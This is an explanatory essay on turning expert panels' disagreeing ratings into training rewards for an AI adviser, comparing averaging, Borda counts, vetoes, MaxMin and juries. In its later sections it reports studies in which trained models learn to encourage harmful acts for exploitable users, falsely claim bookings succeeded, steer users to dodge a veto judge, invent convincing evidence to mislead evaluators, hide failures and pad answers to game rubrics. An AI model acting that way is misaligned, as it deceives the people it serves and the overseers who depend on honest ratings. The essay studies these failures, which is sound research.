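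AI raters also seem to do better with narrow questions. In *RubricsTree* (2026), an AI grader of health advice reached an ICC of 0.29 with six human experts when it worked from general principles, and 0.88 when it worked from yes-or-no criteria. These figures measure an AI rater's agreement with people, and the same change might improve agreement among people less.

Raters can also reach agreement through adjudication, in which they discuss a disagreement until they settle it. *Moving Beyond Medical Exam Questions* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) used this method to write questions about psychiatric practice. One clinician proposed a question and its best answer, a colleague checked them, and they resolved conflicts by debate. The questions on diagnosis, treatment and monitoring had one correct answer each. Those on record-keeping and triage, such as whether to admit someone to hospital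 against their will, were designed to have several plausible answers. When eight experts rated the options for these ambiguous questions, their agreement (alpha) ranged from slightly below 0 to 0.8, depending on the question.

Most of the ambiguous questions still had one or two options that were plainly wrong. A panel rating the merger advice might agree to reject an answer that misstates the price, but disagree about how strong the adviser's warning should be. If so, expert panels would be better at catching bad advice than at choosing between two reasonable answers.

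Adjudication can't explain why the VERA-MH clinicians agreed so well, because the researchers calculated alpha from their independent ratings. Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussion may produce conformity instead of better judgement. The specific items, the training and the shared employer are all plausible explanations for the clinicians' agreement. To separate them, the same raters would have to score the same answers with both kinds of rubric, which neither team tried.

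### Mistakes, values and guesses about the person

Suppose three panellists mark down the adviser's warning about the merger. One has overlooked a debt that makes the price too high. Another has seen the debt but thinks an adviser should not reopen a decision that a client has already announced. The third assumes that the chief executive has signed the contracts, so a warning would come too late. Their ratings look identical in the preference data, but a developer would need to respond to each differently.

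Mistakes are the simplest source of disagreement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls this noise and attributes it to lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and errors that a developer can find and fix. Experts produce noise too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reexamined breast biopsies with ambiguous abnormal cells agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. Clearer instructions, more time and more raters all help reduce noise.

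Panellists with different values can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. The panellist who wants to respect the announcement and a colleague who wants to protect the shareholders may agree on every fact about the merger. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined why raters choose different answers. It found many disagreements of this sort over style, as well as over which of two refusals was better. Hiring more raters would show a developer how common each view is, but not which one the adviser should follow.

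Raters also disagree because they imagine different people. Rater B told the interviewers, "I might imagine a different person than you do." HealthBench provides a measure of this, because a separate group of physicians labelled many of its conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the physicians rating the answers disagreed in 28.0% of cases. When the conversation was clear but the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. So these physicians could agree on how an answer should handle a hard medical question, but they agreed less often when they had to fill in facts about the patient.

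Giving raters those facts might therefore reduce disagreement, although deciding what a panel can properly learn about the person advised is a separate problem. The benefit may also be limited. The labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, perhaps because they described whole conversations and not the specific answer and criterion that physicians were judging. The sources of disagreement can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that people from different groups may read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways. A panellist who has run a family firm and one who has worked for an investment bank might each fill the gaps in the chief executive's question by thinking of the clients they know best.

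A developer could separate the three sources of disagreement with a small experiment. Raters would score some of the same answers again after a few weeks, to show how often they contradict themselves. Half the panel would get more information about the person advised, to show how much of the disagreement came from guesswork. Differences that neither step explained would probably reflect values or expertise. Neither Jafari's psychiatrists nor HealthBench's physicians judged the same answer twice, so the share of their disagreement that came from mistakes is unknown. Jafari and colleagues rely on interviews instead, and people who explain their ratings afterwards may describe tidier reasoning than they used. This is less of a concern for boundaries, where Rater C gave 332 of 360 answers the same score.

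## How should a split panel become one training signal?

Suppose the developer has corrected the careless mistakes and the panel still disagrees about the merger. Training requires a single score for each answer, so the developer needs a rule for aggregating the ratings. The same ratings can teach the chief executive's adviser to recommend going ahead or waiting, depending on the rule. If the developer doesn't choose one, the way reward models learn determines it by default.

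### Averages and majorities

Suppose 100 panellists judge three answers to the chief executive: proceed with the merger, delay it, or stop it. She hasn't said how much cash her company holds. Fifty-five panellists assume it has ample reserves and rank the answers "proceed, delay, stop". The other 45 assume it has none and rank them "delay, stop, proceed". The table gives invented scores out of ten that fit these rankings.

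| Answer | Score from each of the 55 | Score from each of the 45 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | 2 | 6.4 |
| Delay | 5 | 7 | 5.9 |
| Stop | 3 | 5 | 3.9 |

Averaging the scores favours "proceed". The main advantage of an average is that it takes account of how strongly people feel, but it also rewards exaggeration. If the 45 gave "proceed" a 0 instead of a 2, its average would fall to 5.5 and "delay" would win. Panellists can have the same effect unintentionally if some use the whole scale and others stay near the middle. NVIDIA's rule of averaging the three closest scores limits the influence of extreme ratings, but when five raters split three to two, it may discard the minority's scores.

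A majority vote also favours "proceed", which beats each of the other answers by 55 to 45. Panellists gain nothing by exaggerating, because each has one vote per pair. But the vote doesn't measure strength of feeling, so "proceed" would still win even if the 45 were sure it would bankrupt the company. Majority voting can also fail to produce a winner. If three equal groups ranked the answers "proceed, delay, stop", "delay, stop, proceed" and "stop, proceed, delay", each answer would beat one rival by two to one and lose to the other by the same margin.

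### What a reward model does with pooled choices

Most developers pool all raters' choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model on them, rather than averaging scores or holding votes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this procedure amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point each time a rater prefers it to another answer. With three answers, a rater's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none.

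| Answer | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 55 × 2 = 110 | 45 × 0 = 0 | 110 |
| Delay | 55 × 1 = 55 | 45 × 2 = 90 | 145 |
| Stop | 55 × 0 = 0 | 45 × 1 = 45 | 45 |

"Delay" wins, although a majority prefers "proceed" to it. The reason lies in how the reward model fits its scores. It has one number for each answer, $r$, and turns the difference between two numbers into a predicted chance of winning. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

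$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_c)}} = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a, c)$$

Here $p(a,c)$ is the share of raters who prefer answer $a$ to answer $c$. For "delay", the right-hand side is 0.45 (against "proceed") plus 1.00 (against "stop"), or 1.45. For "proceed", it is 0.55 plus 0.55, or 1.10. These sums are the Borda scores divided by 100. The left-hand side grows as an answer's own score rises, so the answer with more total wins gets the higher score.

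Solving the equations puts "delay" about 0.53 above "proceed", and "stop" about 0.99 below "proceed". The reward model therefore predicts that 63% of raters would choose "delay" over "proceed", but only 45% did. "Delay" scores higher because every rater preferred it to "stop", and the split between people who love "proceed" and people who reject it can't be represented by a single score.

The result assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often. If the developer never showed anyone "stop", "proceed" would beat "delay" by 55 to 45, and the reward model would rank "proceed" first. Including an answer that nobody ranks first can therefore change what the adviser learns. The developer could also get "proceed" by replacing the individual choices for each pair with the majority's choice before training.

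"Delay" may well be sensible advice for someone whose reserves are unknown. But the data doesn't include either group's assumption, so the developer sees a preference for delay and can't tell that the panel was divided about cash. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects the ratings but isn't available to the reward model. A rater's identity, mood or reading of the instructions can also be hidden context.

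Hidden context often does little damage. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking generally matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. The two rankings can differ when people disagree more about some answers than others. In their example, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose information they may need to afford college.

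Better analysis of the panel's choices can't fully show how much is at stake for each group. Suppose half the panel prefers a warning about the price and half prefers praise. The recorded choices would be the same whether the first half cared a great deal and the second hardly at all, or the reverse. To learn how much each half cares, a developer has to ask panelists for more than a choice.

The Borda count also gives panellists a reason to misreport their views. If 36 of the 55 falsely ranked "delay" below "stop", the score for "delay" would fall from 145 to 109, and "proceed" would win with 110. Hired outsiders have little to gain from this, but investors in the deal might have more.

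### Vetoes

A developer more worried about harmful advice than about missing the best advice could let any panellist veto an answer. If a score below 3 counts as a veto, the 45 rule out "proceed", and "delay" beats "stop" on average score. A veto suits errors that everyone would recognise once pointed out, such as a misstated purchase price, because one attentive panellist is enough to stop them.

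Vetoes become less useful as the panel grows, because mistaken ones accumulate. If each panellist wrongly rejects a good answer 5% of the time, independently of the others, a panel of 10 passes it 60% of the time, a panel of 25 passes it 28% of the time, and a panel of 100 almost never does. The decline would be slower if panellists made the same errors, because they would veto together. Vague answers may survive because nobody objects to them. A single panellist who thinks advisers should respect announced decisions could veto a warning about the price. Requiring two or three vetoes to reject an answer would reduce mistaken rejections, but the panel would miss errors that only one person noticed.

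### Protecting the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training the adviser to serve whichever group of raters it currently serves worst. Their method first finds the groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats until the groups settle. The adviser then trains towards

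$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; F_u(\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the adviser and $F_u(\pi)$ is the average score that group $u$'s reward model gives its answers. (The full method also subtracts the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.) At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest score and adjusts the adviser to raise it. In the merger example, the lowest group score is 2 for "proceed", 5 for "delay" and 3 for "stop", so this rule favours "delay".

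The paper's case against a single reward model is what it calls an impossibility result. Each group does worse than it would with an adviser trained only for that group, and the lower bound on this gap rises as the group becomes smaller or its tastes more unusual. The name overstates the result, because any single adviser will disappoint groups that want incompatible things, and MaxMin can only change how that disappointment is distributed.

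Chakraborty and colleagues tested the problem using GPT-4, rather than people, to play raters from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the first group's choices correctly 66.8% of the time and the second group's 70.4% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy rose to 71.6% for the first group and fell to 42% for the second, worse than guessing.

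The MaxMin study then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three datasets, once with a single reward and once with MaxMin, and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with the starting model's. With a single reward trained on a ten-to-one mix of the two groups, the model's answers won 45% to 46% of the time on the smaller group's preferred style. With MaxMin they won 56% to 60% of the time, and results for the larger group also improved slightly. But MaxMin seems to have learned its groups from an even split of raters, so it is fairer to compare it with a single reward trained on equal groups. In that comparison, MaxMin improved the same group's result by only 2 to 8 percentage points, in tests of 50 questions each.

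In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive sentiment and the other wanted short answers, and a model can easily write something both positive and short. But it can't tell the chief executive both to sign and to wait. When one answer can't satisfy both groups, MaxMin may give a small group great influence, even if its view rests on an error. The method also treats a 4 from one group as equal to a 4 from another, so a group of strict markers could look badly served whatever the adviser said, and training would keep adjusting the adviser to raise that group's scores.

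### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (2022), by Gordon, Lam and colleagues, proposed a more deliberate method. The developer trains a model to predict how each rater would judge an item, then specifies a jury. The system gives the verdict it predicts those jurors would reach. For the merger, a developer might specify four people who have run acquisitions, four investors and four employees of companies that merged.

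This approach forces the developer to state whose views count, whereas in pooled data that depends on who happened to sign up. It also allows different juries for different questions without collecting new ratings. But the jury's composition can settle the outcome in advance. Under majority voting, a jury of twelve would choose "proceed" if seven members assume ample reserves, and "delay" if only five do. A juror's predicted vote may also be wrong, especially if the juror has rated few similar items or the system treats their background as a guide to their opinion.

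### Keeping the whole distribution

A developer can train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of reducing the panel to one number at the start. Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions, one that predicts an average and a spread and one that predicts a probability for each of ten possible scores. A wide range is a sign of hidden context. The range would be wide for "proceed", because the panel is split between enthusiasm and rejection, and narrower for "delay".

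Training needs a single number, so the developer must decide which part of the range to use. Scoring each answer by the low end works like a softened veto, because an answer that many people like but some strongly reject scores below one that nobody minds much.

The researchers tried this on HH-RLHF, in which some choices are based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion, so that the reward model couldn't infer the criterion from the question. Then they tested each reward model on 187 pairs of replies to prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

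| Reward model trained on both criteria | Preferred the harmful reply | Picked the more helpful reply to ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, scored by the low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten possible scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten possible scores, scored by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that predicted a range preferred the harmful reply more often than the ordinary model did. They improved only when the researchers scored replies by the low end of the range, which treats disagreement as a reason for caution. Nobody trained a chatbot on these scores, so the table shows which replies the reward models would encourage, not how an adviser would behave.

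Caution of this kind makes sense when the low scores come from people who have spotted a danger, but it works badly for candid advice that divides a panel. If a third of the panellists dislike any challenge to a decision already announced, they will give the warning about the price low scores even if it is accurate, and the adviser will learn from those scores to leave it out.

### Does the rule change the trained model?

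*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the rule for handling raters' disagreement changes how a trained model behaves. The team recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 AI answers to questions about gender, using five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness. About three people rated each answer, and their scores differed 85% of the time. The team then trained seven small models on the toxicity ratings, using five rules for handling disagreement. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1.

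| How the ratings became training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Majority, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One rater's score | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information worth preserving. But averaging also erases the disagreement, and it did about as well as keeping every rating, which weakens that conclusion. Majority voting may have done badly because three raters choosing among five possible scores often all differ, and the rule then picks one of their scores at random. That would explain why it did little better than using one rater's score.

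The amount of data also varied. Requiring unanimity discarded most of the answers, so the poor result in the last row could be due to too little training data. The experiment gives good reason not to discard ratings, but much weaker reason to prefer a full record of disagreement to an average. It also concerned toxicity, where less is usually better, while advice about a merger has no such agreed direction.

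The same team compared models trained on different groups' ratings. Training on women's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.035 more than training on men's. The difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority was 0.084, so in this study the rule for combining ratings made more difference than the raters' gender.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked at what a developer loses by keeping only one winning answer. Twenty Malaysian participants judged AI answers to 107 questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each question with three answers and could accept as many as they liked. On 85 of the questions (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more participants. For a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted practical advice, and two also accepted an answer that balanced moral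 principle against the person's career. A single-winner rule would keep only the practical advice.

The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The figure therefore shows that participants were easy to satisfy, but it doesn't by itself show that the answers reflected distinct cultural outlooks. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct outlooks, but Chua and colleagues present only a few. On 44 questions, answers tied for first place, so the winner depended on an arbitrary tie-break. The team trained no model, so the study shows what a rule discards but not how much training with that rule would change an adviser.

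Keeping disagreement also means keeping ratings from people who had no real view. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research from the 1960s in which people often gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. When the researchers removed the raters who judged equivalent items most inconsistently from two datasets of ratings of AI, the majority's verdict on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They recommend excluding or downweighting ratings with no opinion behind them, rewriting instructions that people read differently, and preserving disagreement only where views stay stable. This advice is sound, though filtering for consistency could also remove thoughtful people who find a question hard.

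### Would averaging produce advice that no expert would give?

Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate the same answers, and each judged them by different standards. The researchers argue that averaged ratings are "arithmetic compromises" that erase each expert's outlook. They warn that training on such averages could make a model's behaviour incoherent, but they did not train a model to test this.

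Averaging panellists' scores can select a compromise that none of them would have recommended. Suppose half a panel gives "proceed" a 10 and "stop" a 0, and the other half does the reverse, so both average 5. "Delay" wins if everyone gives it a 6, but loses if everyone gives it a 4. So a compromise wins only when panellists think it is better than an even chance of getting their first or last choice. An answer that everyone considers foolish, such as signing the contracts while telling the bank that the deal is off, gets low scores from both halves and can't win.

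That protection covers only answers the panel has seen. A reward model also scores new answers, and it may have learned that decisive language pleases one half of the panel and caveats please the other. It could then give a high score to an answer that firmly recommends signing and also lists reasons to wait, even though neither half would endorse it. No experiment discussed here tested for this, but it seems more likely than averaging itself to produce incoherent advice.

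Compromise can also be defended, because hedged advice can be better than anything a confident expert would say when the adviser doesn't know a fact that matters. If proceeding without reserves would ruin the company and a month's delay would do little harm, waiting is right even if reserves are probably ample, and each of the 100 panellists would have been wrong to be certain.

But a panel's split is a poor measure of that uncertainty. The panellists were guessing about the company's reserves, perhaps from companies they knew, so the fact that 55 of them assumed ample reserves doesn't mean there is a 55% chance that the company has them. The reply also doesn't cover disagreements over values. If some panellists put shareholders first and others put employees first, a middle course might suit nobody, and nothing discovered later would show that it had been prudent.

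### When the adviser should show the split

The cash example has a better answer than the three the panel saw: "If you could cover the costs for a year without new borrowing, proceed; if not, delay." Suppose the 55 give this conditional answer a 9 and the 45 give it an 8. It then wins on average score, on Borda count and under the rule that protects the worst-served group. "Proceed" still wins under majority voting, because the 55 rate it one point higher. Adding a good answer to the options can therefore help more than changing the rule, but the developer has to find out why the panel split before anyone can write that answer.

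When the panel's split depends on something the chief executive knows and 100 outsiders can only guess, the adviser should ask her or give conditional advice. Telling her that 55% of experts favour the merger would be worse, because the figure reflects their guesses about her bank balance and she would probably take it as support for the plan she has already announced.

Panellists may instead split over values, agreeing on the likely effects of the merger but not on how many jobs are worth losing for a higher profit. The adviser then has no expert finding to report on that question, so it should describe the choice, give the strongest reason on each side, and let her decide. It can still be firm about what the panel agreed on, such as that the price is well above what similar companies have sold for.

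The adviser should not present a split that comes from mistakes or from panelists with no real view, because that would make a settled question look open. Someone who wants to proceed could then use the apparent controversy to dismiss a sound warning. When a person is in immediate danger, the adviser should first give one clear instruction, even if clinicians disagree about how to word the rest.

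## Will the adviser learn to please the panel instead?

Training makes the adviser better at scoring well under whichever aggregation rule the developer picks. If the panel rewards something other than good advice, the adviser learns to provide that.

Raters' existing tastes are the starting point, but training can make their effect much larger. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines gaming of AI raters as a rise, while training goes on, in the average amount that the raters' biases, $B$, add to the adviser's scores:

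$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[B] > 0$$

The adviser can learn to please the panel even if the raters don't change. If the panel gives slightly too much credit for a cautious tone, that does little harm while the tone of the answers varies by accident, but more once the adviser has learned to use that tone every time.

Suppose experienced bankers and lawyers rate the merger advice. They have seen clients ignore warnings and then sue, so they like replies that recommend an independent valuation, set out the risks on both sides and tell the chief executive to consult her board. They also like replies that use their own valuation method. None of this is bad advice, but suppose the facts show that the price is 20% too high. A reply that says so bluntly will get a low mark from any panellist who disagrees, while one that puts the price "towards the upper end of a defensible range" will offend nobody.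 The chief executive wants to go ahead and will probably read that phrase as permission. An adviser trained to please the panel could therefore leave her as likely to overpay as one that flattered her.

Caution meant to please the panel is harder to notice than flattery. People can usually spot flattery aimed at someone else, but professional caution looks like quality, especially to professionals. Tests for sycophancy would show an improvement because the adviser has stopped praising the person it advises. That person might notice that the advice has become useless, but her ratings no longer count.

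### Employees who report what the boss thinks

Economists have studied a similar problem among employees. Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm relies on subjective evaluation. This incentive is a side effect of the firm's attempt to make people work hard.

Suppose an analyst has to value a company. Her manager can't see the true value or how hard she worked, so he compares her figure with his own rough estimate and pays her more the closer the two figures are. Her research points to a value of $80 million, but she has heard that he thinks the company is worth about $100 million. She earns most by reporting her best guess of his estimate, which will be somewhere above $80 million. The more she knows about his opinion, the less her own research affects her report.

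A panel changes this incentive without removing it. Averaging leaves the opinions that panellists share, and an adviser still earns most by matching those.

Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. The nearest equivalent for a developer is to train less on the panel's ratings, by stopping early or by penalising drift from the starting model more heavily. But a worker on a flat wage has less reason to do the research, and an adviser trained little on the ratings learns little from what the panel gets right.

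Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, argued that even though bureaucratic rules are known to give inefficient results, firms use them to allocate rewards, partly because monitoring supervisors' decisions directly can create yes-men. A rubric for rating advice is such a rule, and it has its own weaknesses.

An adviser may pander even when it wants nearly the same thing as the person it advises. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, modelled an adviser who recommends one of several projects to someone who could reject them all. The adviser sometimes recommends the project that looks better, although both would gain more from another. In the merger case, buying a single division of the rival might be the best plan but look odd. An adviser who expected a sceptical audience to dismiss that plan would recommend something more conventional.

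These theories describe people who understand their situation and choose what to report. Training can push a language model toward the same behavior even if the model understands nothing about its raters.

### Simulated users and a judge with a veto

Williams and colleagues trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. They began with a version of Llama 3 that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their scenarios. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage drug use and theft when users wanted encouragement, and to claim it had booked a flight when the booking had failed.

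In a more realistic version of the therapy scenario, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. Background notes gave clues to each user's character, and the model learned to give harmful encouragement to that 2% and appropriate advice to the others. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have had about a 36% chance of seeing none with an exploitable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the change either.

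The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini as an outside judge to veto harmful conversations, so that the model would not learn from them. They tried several versions, including one that gave the judge written principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked well everywhere.

In the booking task, the veto stopped the model from learning to lie about failed bookings. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users who dropped the idea had no failed booking to complain about, and the judge often missed this steering. The chief executive's adviser might also learn to avoid outright praise and steer the conversation towards how to announce the merger.

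This experiment tested adding a veto to users' ratings rather than replacing those ratings with a panel's. The judges were AI models standing in for people, and the adviser still earned its reward by satisfying simulated users. If the panel's ratings had been the only reward, satisfying users would have earned the adviser nothing, and it would not have learned to steer people away from booking unless the raters liked it. The result is a strong warning against keeping the chief executive's approval as the reward and adding a panel to remove the worst answers.

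Williams and colleagues also give a good argument for outside raters. An adviser usually has a lot of information about its user and none about the annotator who will rate a particular answer. It can therefore exploit only weaknesses that are common enough among raters to raise its average rating. The main exception is when raters hold the conversation themselves, as the workers who produced HH-RLHF did, because they then reveal things about themselves.

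The argument is sound, but it depends on how varied the pool is. If 2% of a panel have an unusual weakness, the adviser can't save its manipulative answers for them, and the other 98% will mark those answers down. But if nearly everyone on the panel admires caution, the adviser can please them by sounding cautious, without knowing who is rating. A question can also reveal what sort of person will rate the answer. If a developer sends merger questions to bankers and questions about distress to clinicians, the adviser can learn a different style for each.

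### Human evaluators who became easier to fool

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that models can learn in training to exploit outside human judges. The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. The team recruited 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering to judge the passage answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each passage answer and ten for each program, and earned more for judging correctly. They had no stake in the answers and didn't know whether a model had been through preference training.

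The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one using a reward model built from careful, untimed human evaluations of similar arguments and the other using one built from Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests that imitated how people in a pilot study had checked programs. The table shows how evaluators' judgements changed after training. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

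| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, careful evaluations | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

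The models had become better at defending mistakes. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, or made up plainly irrelevant evidence. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, which included authoritative-sounding statistics, was more convincing. The programming model wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the checks people were likely to try. Some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests.

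Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for correct answers, its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from training itself.

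The evaluators had supplied none of the ratings used in training, so they were already a second panel. The trained models still misled them, because the evaluators had much the same weaknesses as the people whose judgements had shaped the reward. The researchers found the errors only because they had an answer key.

These results may not fully apply to the merger, because the models were small, the tasks had definite answers, and three minutes is very little time to check a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). A panel of bankers with a day and the company's accounts would catch more. But advice usually has no answer key, so if a panel became easier to fool, the developer might see only rising ratings.

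### Raters who see only part of what happened

More time won't help with things the raters can't see. An adviser may search the web, read company records or run calculations before it replies, and the panel may see only the reply. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this mathematically. They assumed that an evaluator guesses what happened behind the scenes and rates the average value of the possibilities. Training then rewards how good the work looks to that evaluator, $G_{\text{obs}}$, instead of its true value, $G$. The evaluator's overestimate is

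$$E^{+} = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G)$$

Suppose the adviser tries to find out what the rival company owes and fails. If it admits this, the reply is worth 4 points to the chief executive, and the panel gives it 4. If it says nothing about debts, the reply is worth only 1, because she may assume that there are none. But panellists can't tell a hidden failure from a successful search that found nothing worrying, which would be worth 6. If they think there is a probability $p$ that the adviser is hiding a failure, they rate its silence at

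$$1 \times p + 6 \times (1 - p) = 6 - 5p$$

A silent reply scores higher than an honest one whenever $p$ is below 0.4. At $p = 0.2$, the panel gives the silent reply 5 points, which is 4 too many. Adding panellists doesn't help, because they all see the same reply.

Suspicious raters cause a different problem, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. They give the example of a doctoral student who has an hour a week with a supervisor. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report on last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour proving that it was done, which leaves no time to plan what comes next. An adviser facing a suspicious panel might likewise describe every comparable deal it examined and bury the warning about the price on the sixth page.

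They proved that at least one of these two faults must appear if events fully determine what the evaluator observes and training has found a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't truly best. Compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best, the trained policy must inflate how good its work looks, sacrifice real value to avoid being underrated, or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a single evaluator with fixed preferences, so it establishes the direction of the incentive but not how often real advisers behave this way.

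The most direct remedy is to show the panel more of the adviser's work. Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators question the system about what it did, or combining many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones from people who saw everything. They also tried including the evaluator's likely beliefs in the reward calculation. In three of four toy cases, this led to the best action where ordinary training had not. In the fourth, the ratings fit more than one account of what the evaluator wanted, and modelling the evaluator's beliefs better couldn't show which was right.

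### Do several reward models slow gaming?

The adviser usually trains against a reward model or an AI rater, so an obvious precaution is to use several (an ensemble) and average their scores or take the lowest. An answer that exploits a quirk of one model should then gain little from the others.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested this with ensembles of reward models trained on human preference data. The ensembles reduced gaming but did not end it. They worked better when their members were pre-trained separately than when they differed only in their final training. Even so, members often made the same mistakes, which the system being trained learned to exploit, and several real examples of gaming got past every member.

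Later theory explains the pattern. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if $n$ reward models are right on average, the loss from training on their combined score shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Going from 4 models to 16 would halve the upper limit on the loss. If the models share a bias, adding more of them instead brings the adviser closer to the best possible performance as measured with that bias.

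A larger ensemble can also appear to work until late in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems using the judgements of several AI evaluators. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, as had also happened with one evaluator. The decline would have looked like further progress to a developer who tracked only the reward.

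The quality of the raters matters as well as their number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, with one AI rater checking each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger AI raters from different companies checked the same answers but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria the training rater had just started crediting were rejected by all three outside raters.

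| Training rater | Newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected, medicine | Same, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A stronger rater therefore prevented gaming from growing but didn't eliminate it. Both raters made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or mentioned only the right general topic. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak rater did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. This supports stopping training early if the developer has an independent way to tell when.

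Even a strong rater can't make up for an incomplete list of criteria. The three outside judges compared the medical model trained with the strong rater to the model it started from. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

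This complicates the case for giving panellists specific questions. Narrow criteria seem to help raters agree, and they make ratings less sensitive to charm. But they also give the adviser a list of things to include. If panellists check whether the merger advice mentions financing, regulators, company culture and legal counsel, the adviser will learn in training to mention them all, and the warning about the price may become one bullet point among fourteen. The rubric would need to deduct marks for padding and for hiding the main conclusion.

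Gaming doesn't always cancel the benefits of training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested a model trained on rubrics that experts had helped to shape. Two AI judges from different model families, which played no part in the reward, scored the model without using the rubric. Average quality rose from 0.743 to 0.755 in one setting and from 0.753 to 0.762 in another. The gains were small, but both judges found them.

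All of this work concerns AI raters. It is evidence about human panels mainly because a developer would usually train a reward model to imitate the panel, and the adviser could then exploit the weaknesses of both the panel and the reward model.

### Models that reason about how they will be graded

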